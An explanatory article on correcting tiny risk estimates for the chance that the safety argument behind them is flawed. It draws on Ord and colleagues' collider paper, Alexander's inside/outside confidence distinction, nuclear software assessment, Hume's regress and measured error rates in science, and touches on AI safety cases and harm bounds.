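# Accounting for the chance that an AI safety argument is itself flawed

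## What is the worry, and who raised it?

People who build dangerous machines or run risky experiments usually have to argue that their work is safe. They may offer a risk calculation, a mathematical proof or a long written case. When a failure would be most serious, the argument often ends with a very small estimate of its probability. That estimate is harder to interpret than it looks, because whoever produced it may have made a mistake.

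Suppose a scientific report concludes that the probability of some catastrophe is one in a billion. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) calls it naïve for a reader to simply adopt that figure, because the people who wrote the report could have made a serious mistake. Their figure is the probability of catastrophe if their reasoning is sound. Everyone else wants to know the overall probability, which also takes into account the possibility that the reasoning is flawed.

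The risk from cases where the argument is flawed can easily be much larger than the original figure. Nobody would expect a billion arguments to all be free of serious error, even if each looked watertight to a careful reader. So the probability that a given one is flawed is far above one in a billion. In Ord and colleagues' example, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw. This brings the overall probability to just over one in a million, a thousand times the one-in-a-billion figure stated in the report.

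Authors can partly allow for their own mistakes by admitting that one part of their argument may be wrong and adding a second line of reasoning for the same conclusion. But Ord and colleagues point out that no argument can fully allow for its own failure, because judging how reliable it is requires a further argument, which could also contain a mistake.

### Some terms

A *safety argument* is the reasoning behind a claim that something is safe. For example, an engineer might add up the heaviest traffic a bridge will carry, compare the total with the strength of the steel, and conclude that the bridge is safe. Ord and colleagues sort the ways such an argument can fail by where the mistake lies. The engineer may rely on incorrect science (a failure of *theory*), apply good science badly to this bridge, say by ignoring the wind (*model*), or make an arithmetic mistake (*calculation*).

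A *proof* is stricter in that each step must follow necessarily from earlier steps or from the starting assumptions. For instance, two odd numbers always add up to an even number, because each is an even number plus one, and the two leftover ones make a pair. If the steps are right and the assumptions hold, the conclusion covers every case, so there is no need to test examples.

A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. A lift's specification might include the rule that the cabin never moves while the doors are open. The people who write specifications can forget things, so a lift could meet that rule and still close its doors on somebody's hand.

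*Formal verification* means proving mathematically, usually with software that checks each step, that a system meets its specification. For the lift, a program could check every combination of door position, button press and motor state that the control software allows, and confirm that none leads to the cabin moving with its doors open. An inspector who rode the lift a thousand times would check only the combinations that came up on those rides. However, the proof applies only to the lift as its designers described it. If they assumed that the door sensor always works, the proof does not cover what happens when the sensor sticks.

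A *harm bound* is a computed upper limit on the probability that an action or system causes harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. If a self-driving car covers a million miles and the test driver never has to step in, its failure rate is probably less than one in a million miles. "Probably" is fairly weak here, because a car that fails once every million miles on average would still have about a 37% chance of covering a million miles without failing. The limit also holds only while the roads stay as they were during the test. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them. The old figure might then no longer apply, and rechecking the calculation would not reveal the problem.

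### The collider

The argument came out of a dispute about physics. In 2008 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was about to switch on the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring that accelerates protons to nearly the speed of light and smashes them together. Some people feared that the collisions would destroy the Earth by creating microscopic black holes or "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets.

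That April, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord took up the question in *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, a post on the Uehiro Centre's ethics blog. He wrote that people who raised the fear were usually given an official calculation, such as a chance of about 1 in 50 million that a strangelet would destroy the Earth. Ord objected that these calculations assumed the physics was right. Physicists of the late nineteenth century, who thought Newton's mechanics was the final theory, would have said that an experiment had no chance of curving space and time. They would have been wrong, despite being at least as sure as CERN's directors were. Physicists in 2008 were in one respect worse placed, since they already knew that their two best theories, relativity and quantum mechanics, did not fit together. They were building the collider partly to find out more.

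His colleague Anders Sandberg, in *More LHC Philosophy, This Time with Demons* (2008), replied on 15 April that the point was simple but important. He noted, however, that nobody knows what the right kind of estimate would look like. To explain why, he borrowed the image of an urn with ten black balls and ten white ones. Anyone can work out the chance of drawing a white ball, until a demon tampers with the urn. The demon may have removed balls, added red ones, or even added frogs. The person drawing now can't even list what might come out, which is a bigger problem than having slightly wrong odds. Sandberg's advice was to muddle on, a bit cautiously, with past experience as the main guide.

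Ord presented a fuller version in July at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. Ronald Bailey, who attended, described the reaction in Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*. Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist who had just presented the laboratory's safety findings, objected furiously that he could apply a one-in-a-thousand chance of error to everything. Ord answered that his analysis should apply only to experiments that put human survival at risk. When Bailey asked for another example of such an experiment, Ord looked surprised and reluctantly said he had none.

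Mangano was right that any argument could be wrong, but the chance of error matters more when more is at stake. As Ord and colleagues say in the paper, an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire is not worth anybody's time, while the same extra chance of a billion deaths is. Bailey doubted the danger for a different reason. Cosmic rays have been producing collisions of this kind throughout the universe for billions of years, and the stars and planets are still there. This evidence should lower anyone's estimate of the risk, but the argument based on it also has steps that could be wrong.

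Protons first went all the way round the ring on 10 September 2008, according to CERN's *The LHC starts up*. Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg, all then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre for large-scale risks, released *Probing the Improbable* as a preprint the same year, and the *Journal of Risk Research* published it in March 2010. They used the collider as their test case and concluded that its safety report should not be the final word. The collider has since run for years without harm, but this is little evidence of who was right. Ord had put the chance of disaster between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, as he told Bailey in a correction to the article, so he too would have expected nothing to happen.

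### Inside and outside an argument

Many readers know the idea instead from a blog post, *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, which Scott Alexander published on 16 December 2010 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. Alexander (2010) uses an election as the example rather than the end of the world. Suppose forecasters at the website FiveThirtyEight build a model that gives the incumbent a chance of more than 999,999,999 in a billion of winning, and you know nothing else about the race. Alexander asks how confident you should be that the incumbent will win.

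Alexander thought a person should be a good deal less confident than that. A political scientist might write a model that has nothing to do with reality, a programmer might leave in a bug that ruins the results, or a staff member might publish the odds under the wrong candidate's name. Each of these errors happens more than one time in a billion. Alexander therefore distinguished two levels of confidence. Confidence *inside* the argument is the number that the model returns. Confidence *outside* it is what a person should believe after considering how far to trust the model. For a safety argument, the inside figure is the stated probability of catastrophe, and the outside figure is the overall probability of catastrophe, including the chance that the argument is flawed.

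Alexander argues that a broken model leaves you roughly where you were before you saw it. If you started at 50–50, as he assumes for simplicity, the chance of a flaw should pull your estimate back towards 50–50. Someone who allows a 1% chance that the model is worthless should therefore put the incumbent's chance of losing at about 1 in 200, even though the model put it at less than one in a billion. This is also his reply to the objection that the mistake could just as well have gone the other way, hiding an even better chance for the incumbent, say 999,999,999,999 in a trillion.

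Not every tiny probability needs this treatment. If a billion people enter a lottery, Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion, and the possibility that we have misunderstood how lotteries work is no reason to raise it. The draw may be rigged, but it is no more likely to be rigged for Bob than for anyone else. With a billion players, one in a billion is the starting estimate, so it doesn't depend on a clever argument. In the election, the incumbent's chance of losing starts at 50% and is low only because of the model, so the estimate is only as reliable as the model.

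Safety arguments are more like the election, but it is harder to choose a starting probability for them. An election between two candidates has a natural one. It is much less clear how likely anyone should have thought black holes under Geneva were before hearing from the physicists.

Alexander applied his distinction to the collider. Some LessWrong users had used the cosmic-ray argument to put the chance of disaster as low as 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>. Alexander was willing to accept such numbers as confidence inside the argument. But he wrote that someone who is only 99% sure the argument is sound can use it to cut their estimate by a factor of a hundred at most, however small a probability the argument implies.

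*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* ends by extending the point to mathematics. Confidence in a theorem is 100% inside its proof, so the only doubt left outside it is whether somebody made a mistake, and mathematicians have had to withdraw plenty of proofs. In *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, the essayist Gwern draws the same lesson from Ord and colleagues: whatever share of proofs mathematicians get wrong limits how sure anyone can be that a very rare disaster will not happen.

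### Why it matters for AI

Advanced AI is an obvious candidate for the second example that Ord could not name in 2008, and some of the first people to worry about it hoped that proofs would help. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, used the name *Friendly AI* for a self-improving AI whose goals stay good for humanity. He wanted proofs that such a system would keep those goals as it rewrote itself. MIRI's message was modest: "If we prove it correct, it might work." Its *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) warns against expecting certainty, since the specification of friendliness may omit something people care about and the proof may contain an error.

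More recently, researchers have tended to aim for a limit on harm. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed *guaranteed safe AI*, a programme for building systems with a quantitative safety guarantee relative to a mathematical model of the world. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derived upper limits on the probability that an AI's next action does harm, which a guardrail could use to decide whether to block the action. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, proved that, under certain assumptions, a particular way of training an AI predictor has only a small chance of producing a dangerous one. AI companies also write safety cases, which often end in an unqualified claim, such as that releasing a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety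 cases* (2025) notes that whoever has to act on such a claim must still ask how confident to be in it.

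## How is the chance of a flaw added to a risk estimate?

Ord and colleagues use a standard rule of probability. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound, so that ¬A ("not A") means that it contains a serious flaw. Any catastrophe must happen either when the argument is sound or when it is flawed. It can't be both, so the two probabilities add up to the overall probability:

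P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and ¬A)

To find the probability that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens anyway, multiply the chance that the argument is sound, P(A), by the chance of catastrophe given that it is sound, P(X|A). The same step for a flawed argument gives the full formula:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

A safety report contains only one of these numbers, the stated probability P(X|A). Someone else has to estimate the probability of a flaw, P(¬A), which also determines P(A), since the two add up to one. They also have to estimate P(X|¬A), the chance of catastrophe that a person should assume on learning that the argument is flawed. This is usually the hardest of the numbers to estimate.

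With the paper's figures, one in a billion for the stated probability and one in a thousand for each of the other two, the sum is:

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) = 0.000001000999

Among a billion such reports, each about a different experiment, about 999 million would have sound arguments, and roughly one of those experiments would end in catastrophe. The other million would have flawed arguments, and a thousand of those experiments would end in catastrophe. That makes about 1,001 catastrophes in a billion, or just over one in a million, and nearly all of them would follow a flawed argument. As Ord and colleagues point out, if the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the report would therefore be a much more likely explanation than one-in-a-billion bad luck.

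The one-in-a-thousand figures are only illustrations. The table keeps the stated probability at one in a billion and shows how the overall probability changes as the other two numbers vary.

| Probability of a flaw | If the risk after failure is 1 in a million | If it is 1 in 1,000 | If it is 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 909 million | 1 in 9.9 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
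| 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

When the risk would be 1 in 1,000 or more if the argument is flawed, the argument's stated probability hardly affects the overall probability. A safety team could spend years lowering the stated figure from one in a billion to one in a trillion and barely change the total.

Safety engineers have come to the same conclusion about aircraft. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) consider a claim that a new system has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure each time it operates, such as on each flight. Suppose the assessors are 99% confident in the claim, and are sure that the chance of failure is no worse than one in a thousand even if the claim is wrong. The same formula then puts the risk on the next flight at up to about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the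 claimed figure. The real risk may be far lower, but proving an even smaller figure with the same 99% confidence would barely lower this upper limit.

The correction matters much less when the stated probability is already substantial. Ord and colleagues give the example of an estimate that moves from 10% to 10.001%, which would rarely change a decision.

### Claims of zero risk

Some reports conclude that a catastrophe is impossible. This makes P(X|A) zero but doesn't change P(X|¬A)P(¬A), the part of the risk that comes from flawed arguments. With the one-in-a-thousand figures, the overall probability is still one in a million. A scientist can therefore be right that a disaster is impossible according to current physics even if there is a real risk of it.

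*Cromwell's rule* also gives a more general reason not to take a zero literally. The rule, named after Oliver Cromwell's plea to his opponents to consider that they might be mistaken, forbids giving any claim about the world a probability of exactly 0 or 1. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) explains that no evidence could change such a probability. Bayes's rule, the standard method for revising a probability, multiplies the old value by a factor that depends on the new evidence, and zero times anything is zero. Someone who gave a strangelet disaster a probability of zero would have to go on believing that the collider was harmless even while watching the disaster happen.

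### Using the formula without exact numbers

Nobody knows the exact values of P(¬A) and P(X|¬A) for a real experiment, but the formula can still rule out some combinations of values. The overall probability, P(X), must be at least P(X|¬A)P(¬A), because the other term in the sum, P(X|A)P(A), can't be negative.

Ord and colleagues applied this to the Large Hadron Collider. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society will accept at most 1,000 expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability), the probability of disaster must be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the safety report had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. The limit of 1,000 deaths was only an illustration, but Ord and colleagues thought it would be overconfident to put the risk given a flaw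 below 0.15% without a substantial argument, and the safety report did not contain one.

### Can you be more confident in a conclusion than in the argument for it?

A person can be more confident in a conclusion than in the reasoning behind it. In the worked example, the argument has a 99.9% chance of being sound, yet the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 99.9999%. People often wrongly shorten the idea of accounting for flawed arguments to the slogan that nobody can be more confident in a conclusion than in the reasoning behind it. If that were true, a 1% chance of flawed reasoning would limit confidence in the conclusion to 99%.

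A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. An engineer may forget to account for wind, and the bridge may stand anyway because its steel is stronger than it needed to be. Similarly, something terrible happens in only some of the cases where a safety argument is flawed.

A statement close to the slogan is true, but it is about how much confidence an argument can guarantee by itself. The philosopher Patrick Suppes proved it as a theorem in 1966, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives its exact form. In a valid argument, where the conclusion must be true if all the premises are, the doubt about the conclusion is never more than the sum of the doubts about the premises. If a valid argument has three premises and each has a 1% chance of being false, the conclusion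 is at least 97% likely to be true. A fourth premise with the same doubt would lower that minimum to 96%. Somebody with other reasons to believe the conclusion can be much surer of it, so the slogan is wrong to treat the minimum as a maximum.

The slogan limits how confident anyone can end up. It is easy to confuse with Scott Alexander's rule, in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, which limits how far one argument can move an estimate. Under that rule, someone who is 99% sure of an argument can use it to cut an estimate by at most a factor of 100. The rule follows from the formula if a broken argument leaves people with the estimate they started from. Suppose they started at 1 in 1,000. There is a 1% chance that the argument is broken, in which case the risk is still 1 in 1,000, so the overall probability can't fall below 1 in 100,000. They can therefore follow the rule and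 still be up to 99.999% confident that the disaster won't happen.

The slogan does hold if catastrophe is certain whenever the argument is flawed. P(X|¬A) is then 1, so the overall probability of catastrophe is at least as high as the probability of a flaw. This assumption is extreme, but an assessor who knows nothing about what happens when the argument is flawed may have no better one.

### The worst case for software

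British regulators faced a problem of this kind in the early 1990s when deciding whether to license Sizewell B, a nuclear power station with a software-based emergency protection system. The software was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 *demands*, or occasions when it has to act. Industry experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. The regulators eventually accepted 1 in 1,000, partly because the station also had a simpler hardware backup for which its designers could make a stronger claim.

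Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, describe a tempting argument from that debate: because the experts were reasonably confident that the software met the 1-in-10,000 standard, they could claim only 1 in 1,000 and treat that figure as certain. The paper calculates how confident the experts would have needed to be to justify this.

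Suppose an expert is willing to say only one thing: with confidence 1 − x, the probability of failure on a demand is below y. The worst case that fits this statement has two parts. If the expert is right, the probability of failure is as high as the statement allows, which is y. If the expert is wrong, the system fails every time. The probability of failure on the next demand is then:

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

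This is Ord and colleagues' formula with a stated probability of y, a probability of a flaw of x, and certain failure if the claim is wrong. The expert would need 99.91% confidence in the 1-in-10,000 figure to keep the result no higher than 1 in 1,000, which is far more than being "reasonably confident".

The doubt x and the bound y count equally in the result, so a tiny y can't make up for a large x. An expert who is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in a billion demands can only support a claim that the chance of failure per demand is at most about 1 in 100.

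Bishop and colleagues concede that a result this pessimistic is unlikely to be of practical use by itself, but it improves quickly as the system runs without failing. An expert who is 99% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 2,000 can at first claim only a rate of about 1 in 95. After 50 demands without a failure, the claim improves to about 1 in 1,750. The first success rules out a system that always fails, and each further success makes other high failure rates less likely. This assumes that the demands are typical of real use and that somebody would notice a failure. Even then, the claimed rate never falls below 1 in 2,000 unless the expert also thinks there is some chance that the system has no faults.

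A reactor's operators can collect such a record because the protection system is one of several safeguards, and they can test it while the reactor is safe. If the first failure would be the catastrophe, somebody has to take that risk to gather the evidence.

### Theory, model and calculation

The formula treats the soundness of an argument as a single yes-or-no matter. To make its probability easier to estimate, Ord and colleagues split it into theory, model and calculation:

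P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

T means the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate, and C that the calculation is correct. For an astronomer working out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, the theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity, and the model involves choices such as whether to include the other planets.

The paper's test for theories and models is whether they are *adequate*, because a false theory can still be accurate enough for the job. Newton's mechanics gives wrong answers about electrons in atoms, but it is accurate enough for designing a bridge.

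Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the astronomer puts the chance of an inadequate theory at 0.1%, of an inadequate model at 1%, and of a mistake in the calculation at 0.2%. The probability that the whole argument is sound is 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.998, or about 98.7%, which leaves a 1.3% chance of a flaw. If a colleague then checked the calculation and removed all doubt about it, the chance of a flaw would fall only to 1.1%, so the astronomer would do better to ask the colleague to check the model.

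Small chances of error also add up in a long argument. In 1999, physicists calculated that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider had less than a 2-in-a-billion chance per year of producing a dangerous strangelet. Ord and colleagues counted around 30 steps in the reasoning. If each step had even a 1-in-10,000 chance of a calculation or modelling error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%. That is more than a million times the physicists' figure for a strangelet, although not every error would have meant that the collider was dangerous.

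The formula for P(A) assumes that the calculation is as likely to be correct with a bad model as with a good one. This seems right for arithmetic, which doesn't depend on whether the numbers describe the world. It is less clearly right for the people doing the work, because a rushed team may both choose a poor model and write faulty code. When mistakes cluster like this, multiplying the separate probabilities somewhat overstates the chance that the argument contains a flaw.

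Ord and colleagues do not assume that theory and model are independent, so the formula uses P(M|T), the chance that the model is adequate given that the theory is. They illustrate the connection with Lord Kelvin's nineteenth-century estimate, based on the Earth's heat, that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Kelvin left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had discovered yet. Leaving it out today would be a flaw in the model, because the theory is now well known. In Kelvin's time the theory itself was incomplete, so no model within it could have fixed the estimate.

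Risk analysts more often distinguish between *parameter uncertainty* (doubt about a model's inputs) and *model uncertainty* (doubt about which model to use). An analyst might run three climate models with thousands of different inputs and report the spread of the results. The spread is useful but covers only the doubts the analyst thought of. If all three models rely on the same mistaken theory, or the same bug affects every run, the results may agree closely and all be wrong. Ord and colleagues added theory and calculation as separate categories to cover such unnoticed mistakes.

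### Could doubt lower the estimate instead?

The objection that mistakes can go either way, which Alexander answered for his election, is sometimes right. Rearranging the formula shows when:

P(X) − P(X|A) = P(¬A) × [P(X|¬A) − P(X|A)]

The left side is the change in the estimate from including the chance of a flaw. It is positive if the risk if the argument fails is higher than the stated probability, and negative if lower. Ord and colleagues accept that it could be either for risks in general. But a stated probability of one in a billion can hardly fall. Even if every flaw meant that the true risk was zero, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw would lower the estimate by only one in a trillion. In the worked example, the same chance of a flaw raises the estimate by about one in a million.

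If a report calls a catastrophe almost certain, the asymmetry is reversed, because an estimate close to 100% can be much too high but only slightly too low. A commenter on *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* made this point about Alexander's election example.

Some critics worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody can prove that holding on to the pencil won't destroy it either. Neither action could plausibly cause a disaster, so the two tiny risks cancel out and give no reason to prefer one. The collider was different because physicists could describe, at least in outline, how it might produce something dangerous.

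### If some doubt always remains, what is the point?

No safety argument can bring the probability of a flaw down to zero, but the product P(X|¬A)P(¬A) only has to be small enough for what is at stake, and people can reduce it. If a second argument supports the same conclusion and its mistakes are independent of the first's, the conclusion loses its support only if both fail. If each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

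### Does the argument apply to itself?

*Probing the Improbable* is itself an argument, so it may contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues agree, and they calculate how much difference this makes. Suppose, very pessimistically, that there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should simply accept the figures in safety reports. In their example this means a 90% chance that one in a billion is the right estimate, and a 10% chance that one in a million is:

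0.9 × 0.000000001 + 0.1 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.0000001

The result is about one in ten million, still a hundred times the figure in the report. Even a reader who thinks the paper is probably wrong should therefore make a large correction. The calculation assumes that the report's figure is the right one to use if the paper is mistaken, but most people who reject the paper would recommend using that figure.

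Another commenter on Alexander's post raised a deeper version of the objection, asking how to allow for the possibility that probability theory is the wrong tool when the only way to weigh that possibility is with more probability theory. Ord and colleagues address this only briefly. Their argument relies on a weak form of decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, and they say a flaw there would be "very big news".

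The philosopher David Hume raised this worry long before the collider, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). In the section "Of scepticism with regard to reason", he observes that even an expert mathematician does not fully trust a new proof at first. The mathematician becomes more confident with each rereading, and more so when friends approve the proof. Merchants don't rely on the accountant's skill alone either, so they design their accounts to catch mistakes. So far Hume is close to Ord and colleagues in holding that people should correct a judgement by considering how often they have been wrong before.

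Hume then argued that the estimate of one's own reliability is also a judgement that could be wrong, and so is any estimate of how reliable *that* estimate is. He thought each new doubt must weaken the original belief a little, until endless repetition left nothing of it. He could find no error in this reasoning, but he did not expect anyone to stop believing things because of it, since people can no more stop judging than they can stop breathing. He also rejected the quick reply that an argument against reason defeats itself by using reason. If the argument works, he said, it weakens both reason and itself.

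One modern answer to Hume is that such doubts do not simply multiply. Suppose each judgement is 99% likely to be right if the judgement above it is right, and 50% likely if the judgement above it is wrong. With one layer of doubt, the original belief has a probability of 99%. A second layer lowers it to about 98.5% and a third to about 98.3%, but it never falls below 98%, however many layers Hume adds. Multiplying 99% by itself a hundred times would give less than 37%, but that would be correct only if a mistake at one level guaranteed a mistake at the level below. The slogan about confidence contains the same error, because it leaves out the chance of being right despite a flaw.

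Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, goes further and denies that anyone has to start on the endless series. He imagines someone who will lose $1,000 if they solve a quadratic equation incorrectly. They have solved 95% of such equations correctly in the past, so they should be willing to pay up to $50 to insure against a mistake. This gives them a good reason to think about their own reliability, but it is much harder to find a reason to think about how reliable the 95% figure is, unless they have new information, such as a record of how well they have estimated their reliability before. Even that would probably change only what they should pay for the insurance, not their answer to the equation. Hume left the argument out of his later *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), and Millican suspects that Hume had come to see the problem.

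For a safety argument, Millican's answer means counting the chance of a flaw once, using the best available evidence on how often such arguments fail. A further correction makes sense if there is evidence that people usually underestimate or overestimate that chance.

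## How often are careful risk assessments wrong?

No large review has counted how many past safety reports contained a serious mistake. Ord and colleagues could not find reliable statistics even on arithmetic errors in risk assessments. Any estimate of P(¬A) therefore has to rely on error rates in similar work, such as scientific papers and laboratory measurements, or on the few safety arguments that failed publicly.

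### Retracted papers

Ord and colleagues started with retractions, in which a journal formally withdraws a published paper. They used an analysis by Cokol, Iossifov and others, which found that journals had retracted about 6.3 of every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical articles from over 5,000 journals. That rate depends on how hard people look for mistakes, and leading journals get more scrutiny than obscure ones. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal were scrutinized as much as the top ones.

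In their worked example, Ord and colleagues assume a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, which is at the bottom of that range and which they call rather optimistic. A journal retracts a paper only if somebody notices a flaw and the flaw is serious, so many flawed papers stay in print. Some retractions, however, are for fraud rather than honest error. Ord and colleagues cite a finding that 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for unintentional errors. Counting only those would lower the modelled range to roughly 0.06% to 0.6%, which hardly matters for such a rough estimate.

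Newer retraction figures are higher but harder to interpret. Baas (2025), in *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions*, matched 39,468 retractions to a database of publications and found that retractions were becoming more common but still affected a small minority of papers. Of about 217,000 scientists with the most-cited careers, 3.3% had at least one retraction, but most of them have written many papers, so the rate per paper is far lower.

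Fraud also inflates the recent counts. According to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026), one journal withdrew 119 papers in October 2026 during an investigation into suspected paper mills, businesses that sell fake research. The raw retraction rate has risen since Ord and colleagues wrote, but this is only weak evidence that they underestimated how often honest researchers make serious mistakes.

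### Mistakes that stay in print

Searching papers for errors directly gives much higher figures. Ord and colleagues cite a check of randomly sampled papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, which found that about 11% of the statistical results were flawed. Most were rounding or copying errors, which rarely change a paper's conclusion. The figure is therefore better evidence of how often careful people make mistakes, and of how much reviewers and editors miss, than of how often a conclusion is unsupported.

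AI systems can now run such checks at scale. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 papers from three leading machine-learning venues. It flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, and an average of 4.7 per paper. More importantly for estimating P(¬A), it classed at least one mistake as potentially substantive in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on the venue.

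The researchers then checked 316 of the flagged mistakes by hand, in 60 papers, and confirmed 263. They also planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers. The system found 60% of these, so it probably missed many real mistakes too. But a mistake counted as "substantive" if it might seriously confuse a reader. For example, one paper described a dataset as a hundred times larger than it was. Most mistakes of this kind would not make a paper's main conclusion unreliable, and the reliability of the main conclusion is what matters for a safety argument.

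Suppose, for illustration, that only one in ten of the papers with a potentially substantive mistake had a mistake that undermined the main claim. The rate of serious flaws would still be about 2% to 4%, well above the range estimated from retractions. Machine-learning researchers often rush to meet a conference deadline, so a safety report that several experts spent a year on should be more reliable, but the new figures still raise the estimate.

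Expert review doesn't remove all of these errors. *FLAWS* (2025), which introduces a test of how well AI systems find errors in papers, cites controlled experiments in which expert reviewers missed major errors and recommended accepting the flawed papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. Litvak had created all seven of the missed errors by deleting something from the paper instead of inserting something false. That is a small sample, but omissions are probably harder to spot because a reviewer has to think of a missing equation instead of just rereading a wrong one.

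Repeating a study is a more demanding test than reading it. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes attempts to replicate 274 positive findings from 164 papers, usually with samples large enough to detect the original effect almost every time. Only 55% of the findings held up by the usual standard, a statistically significant result in the same direction. The study also tried thirteen definitions of success, which gave rates from 29% to 75%. A finding can fail to replicate through bad luck or because the new participants were different, and social scientists study people, who are less predictable than steel or protons. These results therefore don't show that half of all safety arguments are flawed.

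### Simple sums

Ord and colleagues estimated how often calculation alone goes wrong by looking at hospitals, where staff do easy arithmetic and know that a mistake could kill a patient. Across several studies, the median rate of drug errors was about 5% of doses given, and between 15% and 40% of those errors were wrong amounts, so about 1% to 2% of doses were the wrong amount. Risk analysts are probably better at arithmetic than busy nurses and have more time to check it, but Ord and colleagues doubted that they were thousands of times better. They suggested a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake per simple calculation.

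An error rate of about one in a thousand calculations is a judgement rather than a measurement. Even at that rate, an analysis with a hundred independent calculations would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one mistake. Audits of spreadsheets in everyday use have found errors in about 88%.

Most errors are harmless or caught quickly, but some are not. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one company's software used imperial units and NASA's expected metric ones. A group of biologists had to retract five prominent papers on protein structure because a data-processing mistake had produced mirror images of the real structures.

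### Measurements in physics and medicine

*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) is the closest thing to a direct test of very small stated probabilities. Scientists usually report a measurement with an uncertainty, such as 10.0 ± 0.1. Using 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, Bailey counted how often two measurements of the same quantity differed by more than five times their combined uncertainty. If scientists had judged their uncertainties correctly and their errors followed a bell curve, this should happen about 6 times in 10 million.

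| Type of measurement | Share of comparisons that differ by more than five times the combined uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Expected from the bell curve | 0.00006% |
| Medical research | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 3.3% |
| Fundamental constants, such as the speed of light | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 12% |

Disagreements that should have been nearly impossible were 35,000 to 200,000 times more common than the bell curve implies. Physicists did no better than medical researchers, and they were no more consistent about the most important constants than about obscure quantities.

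Some of the errors were crude. One laboratory reported a water sample's radioactivity as 139,352 units, with an uncertainty of less than one, when the true value was about 31. Other errors had causes that would have been hard to foresee. In 1996 a team at Germany's national measurement institute published a value for the strength of gravity that differed from the accepted one by 50 times the uncertainty. The team took eight years to trace the problem to a plausible but false assumption about one piece of equipment. Physicists at the collider that CERN ran before the Large Hadron Collider took several years to discover that nearby electric trains were disturbing the magnets.

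Bailey estimated that top scientists making well-understood measurements with similar methods do much better, with about 0.1% of results this far out. That is still a thousand times the expected rate, and he warned that his estimate may be too low because laboratories that share a method may also share its mistakes and agree on a wrong result. He also found that physics measurements published around the same time agreed better than those published years apart, which suggests that researchers' expectations or shared methods influence their results.

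Bailey's figures are not a direct estimate of P(¬A). Few physicists would trust an error bar in the extreme cases if their lives depended on it, and a safety argument may leave a much larger margin than a measurement does. But an analyst who fits a bell curve to some data and reads off a one-in-a-million chance of disaster makes the same inference that failed in Bailey's data.

### The Brookhaven strangelet report

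Physicists assessing the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory had a strong reason to be careful, because the simple cosmic-ray argument was not enough to show the collider was safe. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary body such as the Moon, the debris flies off at great speed, and a fast strangelet would be less likely to react with ordinary matter. In a collider, two beams meet head on, so the debris can be much slower and therefore more dangerous.

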